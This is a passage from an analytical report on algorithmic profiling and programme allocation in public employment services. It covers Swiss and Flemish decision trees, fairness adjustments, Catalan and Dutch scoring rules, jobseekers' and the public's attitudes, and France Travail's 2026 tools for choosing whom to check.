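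Mascolo and colleagues fitted trees with four to 128 final groups, using characteristics such as education, origin, past earnings and the sector of the last job. When they capped each programme at its existing share of people, the trees did not improve on the caseworkers' allocation. When they allowed more people to have the wage subsidy, employment in the third year rose by up to half a month. They therefore mainly recommend expanding the subsidy, as long as it does not give participating firms an unfair source of cheap labour.

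Several differences may explain why the Flemish tree beat the caseworkers and the Swiss trees did not. Over half of the unemployed people in the Swiss study took part in a programme within six months, against about 6% in the three Flemish kinds of training, so Flanders had a much larger pool of people who might have gained from a place in a programme. Three of the four Swiss programmes did little on average, and moving people between them cannot create many jobs. Mascolo and colleagues also tested their trees on people whose records were not used to build them, which avoids the upward bias that probably affects the Flemish figures.

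In both countries, people of foreign origin gained more from the programmes. In Switzerland, people from outside the country and the EU gained more than Swiss citizens, even after Mascolo and colleagues compared people with the same education and work history. An agency that assigns places by programme effect will often have to decide whether it may use a person's origin.

### Making a tree fair, and what that does to it

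Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, tried to remove the influence of sex and nationality from a decision tree while keeping it readable. They used records of people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Swiss cantons in 2003. They define fairness as women and men, and Swiss and foreign people, having the same chance of being assigned to each programme.

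The table gives the expected months of work over 31 months under each rule. The last column measures how strongly the assignments depend on sex and nationality, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Rule | Months of work | Dependence on sex and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
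| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Black-box rule | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black-box rule adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |

Leaving out sex and nationality reduced the dependence by less than half, because the tree still used age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree, which differ between the groups. When Bearth and colleagues looked only at later months of employment, the tree that left out sex and nationality was less fair by this measure than the tree that used them.

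The ordinary short tree also depended on sex and nationality much more than the black-box rule did. Because the tree uses only a few questions, a single cut-off on earnings can send large groups with uneven mixes of sex and nationality to different courses, while a rule that uses many characteristics divides people more finely. Readers can see this bias in the tree, but that does not reduce it.

The adjustment compares people only with others of the same sex and nationality group. If a foreign woman and a Swiss man each earned 40,000 francs, she may be among the better-paid foreign women and he among the worst-paid Swiss men, so the adjusted tree would treat her as a high earner and him as a low earner. When Bearth and colleagues translate the tree back into francs, each of the four groups gets its own cut-offs. The printed tree therefore splits people first by sex and nationality, the two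 characteristics whose influence the adjustment is meant to remove. An agency would have to explain to the Swiss man why a woman with the same earnings got the computer course and he did not.

The adjusted tree also needs lotteries. Many people share the same answer to a question such as whether they have a degree, so if the cut-off falls within that group, the computer randomly picks a set share of them to send one way. Two people with identical records can then get different courses. That may be fair, but neither could use the rule to predict their result.

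Bearth and colleagues conclude that making the tree fair reduced its gains relatively little. This is true in their data, but the tree had very little gain to lose. The best tree gained 0.04 months over sending everyone on a computer course, which is about a day of work in two and a half years, and the tree adjusted for fairness gained a quarter of a day. The large gain over the caseworkers' 14.53 months comes from giving everyone a course, when only a quarter of people had got one. Bearth and colleagues left out capacity limits to isolate the effect of fairness. If places were scarce, the loss from fairness could be quite different. The best course could also be different now, since computer skills were worth more to a jobseeker in 2003 than they are today.

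Some people also see larger changes than the small average suggests. Compared with the tree that leaves out sex and nationality, the adjusted tree makes 4.9% of people worse off, by one to two months of work on average, and 5.0% better off by about as much. Both groups are older and had lower earnings than everyone else, so the adjustment mostly shifts months of work from some people with weak prospects to others like them.

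Equal shares are not always a sensible aim either. Bearth and colleagues give the example of local-language courses, which would waste native speakers' time if the agency filled them with equal proportions of citizens and foreigners.

### A rule that officials wrote by hand

The Flemish and Swiss trees were built from data. Agencies more often use rules that officials have written from experience, and they rarely test how well those rules predict. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) tests the rules used in Catalonia, where the employment service scores jobseekers by combining their answers to a questionnaire about experience and skills with unemployment rates in their occupation and sector.

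The Catalan rule has two parts. One is a decision tree that puts each person into one of 15 groups, which determines the first kind of help they get. The other adds up points for the person's answers to give an employability score from 0 to 139, which caseworkers use to make later decisions and follow the person's progress. Officials chose all the weights by intuition, much as in Poland, and left out how long the person had been unemployed in the past.

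Junquera and Kern drew random samples of 25,000 registered unemployed people from each of four years between 2017 and 2022 and linked their records of jobs, benefits and programmes. They fitted logistic regressions and machine-learning models to predict long-term unemployment. They compared these models with the rule on how well each method ranks people by risk, as in the German simulation, and on calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 people a 30% risk, about 30 of them become long-term unemployed.

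The machine-learning models did better on both tests, and the improvement in calibration was particularly large. Junquera and Kern single out the random forest, which still performed well in difficult test conditions. They argue that calibration matters because caseworkers tell people their scores, and a false score can harm people by discouraging them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule, which was designed to sort people into kinds of help and never presented as a forecast of long-term unemployment. The statistical models could also use past spells of unemployment, so part of their advantage may come from this information, which officials could have added to the rule.

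The Catalan case also shows that a hand-written rule can be long. Its fifteen groups and score out of 139 are hard to remember, and its weights were not based on data. Junquera and Kern cite a 2017 evaluation by the consultancy Everis in which 45% of caseworkers rated the rule's effectiveness as low or moderate. Caseworkers changed the assigned group in 20% of cases. A published regression would be about as easy to read, and its weights would have been checked against past data. By 2023, a committee of agency staff, unions, employers and local authorities was reviewing the Catalan system.

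### Facts that people can change

Jobseekers can change almost none of the factors in the Flemish tree before their next appointment. The Work Profiler, the Dutch questionnaire tool, also asks about things they can change. According to the Dutch benefits agency, UWV, in the government's algorithm register, the tool uses age, the length of the last job and the maximum length of benefit, as well as how people expect to return to work, how they apply to employers, and whether they think not working has more advantages than disadvantages.

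UWV needs these answers because the tool is meant both to forecast a person's return to work and to give a quick diagnosis of what stands in the way (Wijnhoven and Havinga, 2014, *The Work Profiler*). A caseworker can't change the fact that someone was born in Romania, but can teach someone how to approach employers. Asking about attitudes also treats people less as members of a group, since two neighbours of the same age and trade can give different answers.

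The agency can look up a date of birth, but it cannot check whether someone sees advantages in staying at home. Someone who honestly says they do, perhaps because they are caring for a sick parent, may get a lower score than someone who gives the answer they think the agency wants. Poland's readiness questions had this fault, and an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that unemployed people in Poland tried to game the system.

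The risk of false answers depends largely on what the answers are used to decide. A Polish profile could exclude a person from most programmes. The Dutch score decides how soon someone gets a first interview, so people have little to gain from a false answer. This may be why the Dutch agency, UWV, can be more open than the Polish ministry was. UWV says it published a journal article on the tool's workings and design choices for the sake of transparency, and anyone can read the list of inputs in the register. If UWV used the same answers to hand out scarce training places, people would have a reason to learn which answers would get them a place.

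## What unemployed people and the public accept

*Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports on an October 2021 workshop in Berlin where thirteen unemployed migrants read and discussed a translated version of the Dutch questionnaire. The workshop, though small, is useful because research on profiling mostly relies on agency records and caseworkers' accounts.

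### Thirteen jobseekers in Berlin

The participants were aged 27 to 57 and came from ten countries, and most had refugee status. All were on an 18-month training course for recent migrants, paid for by the German employment agency. In three groups, they discussed past meetings with caseworkers, then took screenshots of the agency's website and drew in services they felt were missing, such as a chat with caseworkers and a choice of language. They also role-played as consultants trying to persuade the agency to offer new services.

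Most participants had no objection to profiling. They assumed that it would resemble the skills tests and psychological assessments they had already taken, and that they would learn something from the result. One expected to feel energized by a good score and to learn from the mistakes behind a bad one. Another thought a low score would be discouraging: "I will not find anything anyway, might as well let it be."

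Their acceptance depended on the agency using the result to guide people, not to pressure them or refuse them support. One of them said, "There is enough pressure."

They also wanted to deal with a person. Several spoke warmly of caseworkers who had opened up new possibilities. One had received funding after convincing a caseworker face to face, and another after the caseworker talked to her teacher. But some had also had bad experiences with caseworkers. One woman had been made to stand outside the door during an appointment, and another had been offered supermarket jobs although she had a degree. Defenders of profiling could cite these bad experiences too, since a model would at least have treated two people with the same record alike.

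Participants also doubted that a computer could see them as whole people. One pointed out that it might record who can write well, but an employer chooses partly on personality. Another said that caseworkers also had too little time to get to know people, and that a week with a coach had produced a much better profile. The participants wanted someone who knew them, which an agency could mistake for a request for more data. Danish caseworkers deliberately keep some of what they learn in conversation out of the file.

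The group was not typical of unemployed people. Everyone in it had won a funded place, and Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they chose people with fairly good German, which left out the most recent arrivals. People whom the agency had turned down might have been less comfortable with scores. The tool the group reviewed also had limited consequences, because the Dutch score decides only how soon a person gets an interview.

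Five months earlier, Scott and colleagues had held an online workshop for academics, developers, officials and campaigners. The participants also preferred the Dutch tool to the Austrian one. They liked that it asks about things such as how people look for work, shows the caseworker a separate score for each obstacle, and automates only the appointment. An experienced caseworker objected to the idea of caseworkers as gatekeepers and described the job as finding out what someone needs and getting it for them.

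Scott and colleagues recommend that tools give unemployed people information in plain language, and that the result should not be binding or determine who gets resources. This would satisfy the condition that the Berlin participants set. But agencies buy profiling tools mainly because they have too few places and need a way to allocate them. If they can't use the score for this, they have to rely on caseworkers, a rule or a lottery, and in Flanders and Switzerland researchers found that caseworkers' choices worked about as well as a lottery. Scott and colleagues accept that their proposal requires changing the purpose of employment services, and that better software would not be enough.

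### Giving the forecast to the person it is about

HECAT, an EU-funded research project, built a tool closer to this idea. Its platform, My Labour Market, was piloted with Slovenia's employment service. It gives predictions to unemployed people themselves instead of sorting them into groups for the agency.

Nobody loses a training place because of such a forecast, so the objections to the Polish and Austrian groups mostly don't apply. A poor forecast could still discourage people, and the risk may be greater if they read it alone at home. The forecasts also have to be well calibrated, as Junquera and Kern argued about the scores that Catalan caseworkers pass on, because people read the percentage itself.

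A pilot of this kind can show whether people understand the forecasts and use them, but not whether they would accept a tool that also allocates scarce places, because nobody in the pilot competes for one.

### What survey experiments have found

Researchers have used survey experiments to ask larger numbers of people about algorithms. Each person reads a short description of a decision and rates how fair it is. The researchers randomly vary one detail, such as whether an official or a computer decides, so any difference in the average ratings comes from that detail.

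Studies conflict on whether people consider decisions by algorithms fairer than decisions by humans. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, found 14 studies that compared the two. In one survey, 54% of respondents thought a computer would make fairer decisions and 33% thought a human would. Other studies, including some on criminal justice, found the opposite.

Acceptance seems to depend largely on the task. According to the review, people rate algorithms as fairer for simple tasks, where they expect a human to be biased, and humans as fairer for decisions they think need intuition or judgement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a later review, cites a survey in which 56% of people found it unacceptable to use an algorithm to assess criminal risk for parole, and 57% objected to automated CV screening. Respondents worried about privacy, unfairness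 and leaving out the human element. This later review also notes that researchers have measured trust in AI inconsistently, which makes studies harder to compare.

Some job centre tasks look simple, such as ranking 10,000 new registrants by risk, while others look like matters of judgement, such as deciding whether a nervous 50-year-old would benefit from a computer course. People might therefore accept a score used to decide who gets the first phone call, as in Flanders, but reject the same score if it were used to decide who gets the course.

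In many agencies, a caseworker decides with an algorithm's score on the screen. The 2021 review cites a study in which people rated such combinations of human and algorithm as the fairest option for complex decisions. In *Humans versus Machines* (2022), Kern and colleagues found that people considered a decision by a human with an automated recommendation as fair as one made mainly by a human, and fairer than one made by an algorithm alone.

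This supports the usual design, but respondents rated a description in which a human really has the final say. In Poland, caseworkers accepted the computer's profile in 99.4% of cases, according to official statistics that Scott and colleagues cite. For some time, Swedish caseworkers needed a committee's approval to put someone into coaching against the tool's advice. People who approve of the description might not approve of these arrangements. Rambjer's results also suggest that giving caseworkers the final say, which people consider fairer, may be less accurate, since Swedish caseworkers' overrides made the targeting worse.

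#### Which characteristics a tool may use

The short Flemish tree would have given every vocational place to people born in the eastern EU, and the Swedish tool recommended programmes to immigrants far more often than to natives. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives some idea of how the public might react to a rule that openly favours a disadvantaged group. Participants rated an algorithm described as fair, as favouring disadvantaged people ("affirmative") or as discriminatory. The table shows the difference between each version's average rating and the control version's, in points on the rating scale.

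| Version | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | +1.14 | +0.88 | +0.57 |
| Affirmative | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.98 |
| Discriminatory | −1.09 | −0.92 | −1.18 |

People rated the affirmative algorithm about two points less fair than the fair one, and not significantly fairer than the discriminatory one. An agency that published the Flemish tree could expect a similar reaction if people saw it as favouring immigrants. Unlike the affirmative algorithm, though, the tree gives immigrants places on the grounds that they gain more from the courses, not to make up for a disadvantage. It is unclear whether the public would see this difference, and the experiment was not about job centres.

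One experiment, reported in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), used the Austrian formula to test how explanations affect people's understanding, because the formula involves conflicts between personal and public interests. People can understand the formula without accepting it, and many of its critics objected because they understood its deduction for women.

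These experiments do not directly test the choice agencies face between a short rule and a black-box model. They do not show whether unemployed people would object more to a readable rule that uses birthplace or to an opaque model that does, or whether they would give up some accuracy for a rule they can check. An experiment could ask unemployed people and the general public about the same training place, while randomly varying the characteristics used to allocate it and whether people can read the rule. It could also vary what happens to the person selected, which seems to have mattered most in the recent French dispute.

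### France: an algorithm for choosing whom to check

On 20 July 2026 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, published an internal document from the employment agency, France Travail, after working on the story with Radio France's investigative unit. The document describes a tool for choosing whose job search to check, which the agency had presented to its AI ethics committee on 10 December 2025. People registered with France Travail must look for work, and a separate team checks whether they do. Those who fail a check can lose their benefit or their place on the register.

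According to Jonniaux (2026), in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*, the agency trained the model on 60,000 past checks, which its staff had labelled "suspect" or "not suspect". The model uses 26 variables to sort people into the same two categories. Leclerc (2026), in *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi*, lists some of them:

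- time since registration and level of education
- past failures, such as a missed appointment
- declared activities, including self-employment
- whether the person has a CV online
- whether they are looking for work in an occupation with a shortage of staff

People the tool marks as suspect go to the top of the list for checking, but it does not impose sanctions itself. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026) reports that the agency had already tried it on 7,000 files. The test covered only people who had left their last job through an agreed termination, a French procedure in which employer and employee both consent to end the contract. The agency wants to extend the model to other groups and send its checking teams a targeted list every month. Since recipients of the minimum income must now register too, the model could eventually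 cover more than six million people.

The French government wants 1.5 million checks on jobseekers in 2027, up from 200,000 in 2017. News reports give different figures for the current level. Olcina (2026), in *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour choisir les demandeurs d'emploi à contrôler*, gives 944,000 for 2025 and Leclerc 730,000, while Martin (2026), in *France Travail*, gives about 500,000 a year at present. Even from the highest of these figures, checks would have to rise by more than half by 2027.

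#### The agency's case

The document says that the tool will remove preconceptions by proposing files "on the basis of objective criteria". France Travail had reasons to want this, since Ma Dada's *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi* (2024), a set of slides released after a freedom-of-information request, lists unequal treatment among the faults of the old system of checks. A model applies the same weights to everybody, an argument other agencies have also used to defend their risk scores.

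In 2024 the head of the agency, Thibaut Guilluy, had already answered earlier criticism from La Quadrature du Net by describing algorithms as aids to caseworkers' decisions, or as a way to free caseworkers from paperwork so that they can concentrate on supporting people (quoted by the trade union Solidaires, 2024). This answer suits a tool that recommends training better than one that lists suspects, since the people on such a list are checked rather than given more support.

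France Travail (2026) also records in its official bulletin that on 23 July, three days after the document became public, the board approved a charter on the ethical use of AI. The board voted on a finished draft, so the charter was probably not a response to the dispute.

#### The critics

La Quadrature du Net objects to the secrecy and to what it sees as social sorting that falls hardest on vulnerable people. It knows the list of variables but not how the model combines them. Leclerc reports that the agency has not answered any request for the source code of its AI tools. 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026) reports that France's Court of Auditors had already warned in January 2026 of high risks for personal data, transparency and bias in the agency's use of AI.

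Delaporte, Aviragnet and other members of parliament had also tried to force the agency to be more open. Their *Amendement n° 708* would have made public the algorithm used to check unemployed people, but parliament rejected it. Another parliamentary text, published by the Assemblée nationale, argues that targeted checks break the principle of equality, while random checks give every unemployed person the same chance of being selected.

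A related case is before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, over the algorithm that the family benefits agency uses to score claimants. La Quadrature du Net lists AlgorithmWatch and the Panoptykon Foundation among the organisations that have joined the case. The two groups had earlier campaigned against the Austrian and Polish profiling tools.

### The same data, for help and for checks

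France Travail also uses an algorithm, MatchFT, to find people who would suit a vacancy or a training course. franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026) reports that the rate of training rose by 17% in the six regions that tested it. La Quadrature du Net complains that MatchFT's code is secret too, but the July dispute was about checks. Tools for offering help have caused disputes in Austria and Sweden, mainly because a score could keep someone out of a programme. People can usually ignore a mistaken offer of help, but someone wrongly selected for a check has to prove that they did nothing wrong.

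Low online activity can have different consequences in Flanders and France. In Flanders, people who score poorly because they do little on the agency's website get an earlier call from a caseworker. In France, the lack of an online CV is one of the 26 variables. If it counts against people, those without one may have to produce evidence of their job search and could lose benefit if they kept none.

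#### What past checks can teach a model

The records differ too, because the French model learned from labels that staff had given, while the Flemish and Austrian models learned from whether people found work, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of them. If staff judged people more harshly after a missed appointment, the French model will treat missed appointments as grounds for suspicion, even if those people were looking for work as hard as others. The records also have no labels for people whom nobody checked. Rambjer faced the same problem of missing outcomes in Sweden, but the gap was smaller there because the Swedish records included outcomes for most people.

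The agency's claim to use objective criteria is therefore only partly true. The model applies the same criteria to everyone, but whom it flags as a suspect is based on earlier human decisions.

#### More accurate and more intrusive

The strongest argument for the tool is that a good model could put fewer people who are looking for work through needless checks. Pillon, Sigalo Santos and Vivès (2024), in *Contrôler les chômeur·ses pour atteindre le plein emploi ?*, studied the agency's checking staff from late 2020 and found that the people these staff dealt with were overwhelmingly looking for work.

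This holds only if the number of checks stays the same. La Quadrature du Net says the 2027 target means 400,000 more checks than in 2026, which implies about 1.1 million in 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of all registered people are not looking for work and that the tool doubles the share of checks that find such a person.

| | Checks | Checks that find someone not looking for work | People looking for work who are checked |
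|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, random selection | 1.1 million | 5% | 1,045,000 |
| 2027, random selection | 1.5 million | 5% | 1,425,000 |
| 2027, selection with the tool | 1.5 million | 10% | 1,350,000 |

In 2027 the tool would spare 75,000 people a check compared with a lottery, but the agency would still check about 300,000 more jobseekers than in 2026. An unemployed person could reasonably object to the plan even if the tool worked well.

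#### A lottery as the shortest rule

Random selection is also a simple rule that everyone can understand. It needs no personal data, and nobody can learn how to avoid it. It catches fewer people who are not looking for work than the French agency's model does, but the agency has not published figures showing how many fewer.

Publishing the model instead would be harder when it selects people for checks than when it selects them for help. Several of the French variables are easy to change, unlike age and birthplace in the Flemish tree, so someone who is not looking for work could upload a CV to avoid suspicion. The Polish ministry used the same argument to keep its scoring secret, and the argument is stronger here. But it doesn't justify refusing to show the model to an independent auditor or to publish error rates for different groups, since neither would help anyone avoid a check.

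#### What people tell a caseworker

In October 2026 La Quadrature du Net published another internal document, about a generative AI tool for the checking teams. Its *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) reports that managers presented the project to the ethics committee on 30 June. At first, the tool would summarise the file of a person already selected for a check, with "points of attention" for staff, but would not choose whom to check or contact anyone. The summaries would save time and help the agency reach its target without hiring.

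The document also sets out longer-term aims, including "continuous" checks and systematic checks by 2030. La Quadrature du Net takes this to mean that software would eventually run the whole process, from selecting people to questioning them by email or text message, and leave only sanctions to staff. The association wants the agency to withdraw the project. The document supports the prediction of more checks, but the details of how software would question people are largely the association's own account of what would be technically possible.

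According to La Quadrature du Net, the file that the tool reads includes interview reports and the caseworker's assessment of the person's needs. People give this information to get help. Someone might tell a caseworker that they have stopped applying for jobs because they are depressed, and a good caseworker would respond by looking for support. If the same note can appear as a point of attention in a check, it is sensible for the person to say nothing. Caseworkers would then know less about the people who need help most, and any profiling model that relies on their notes would have less information too.
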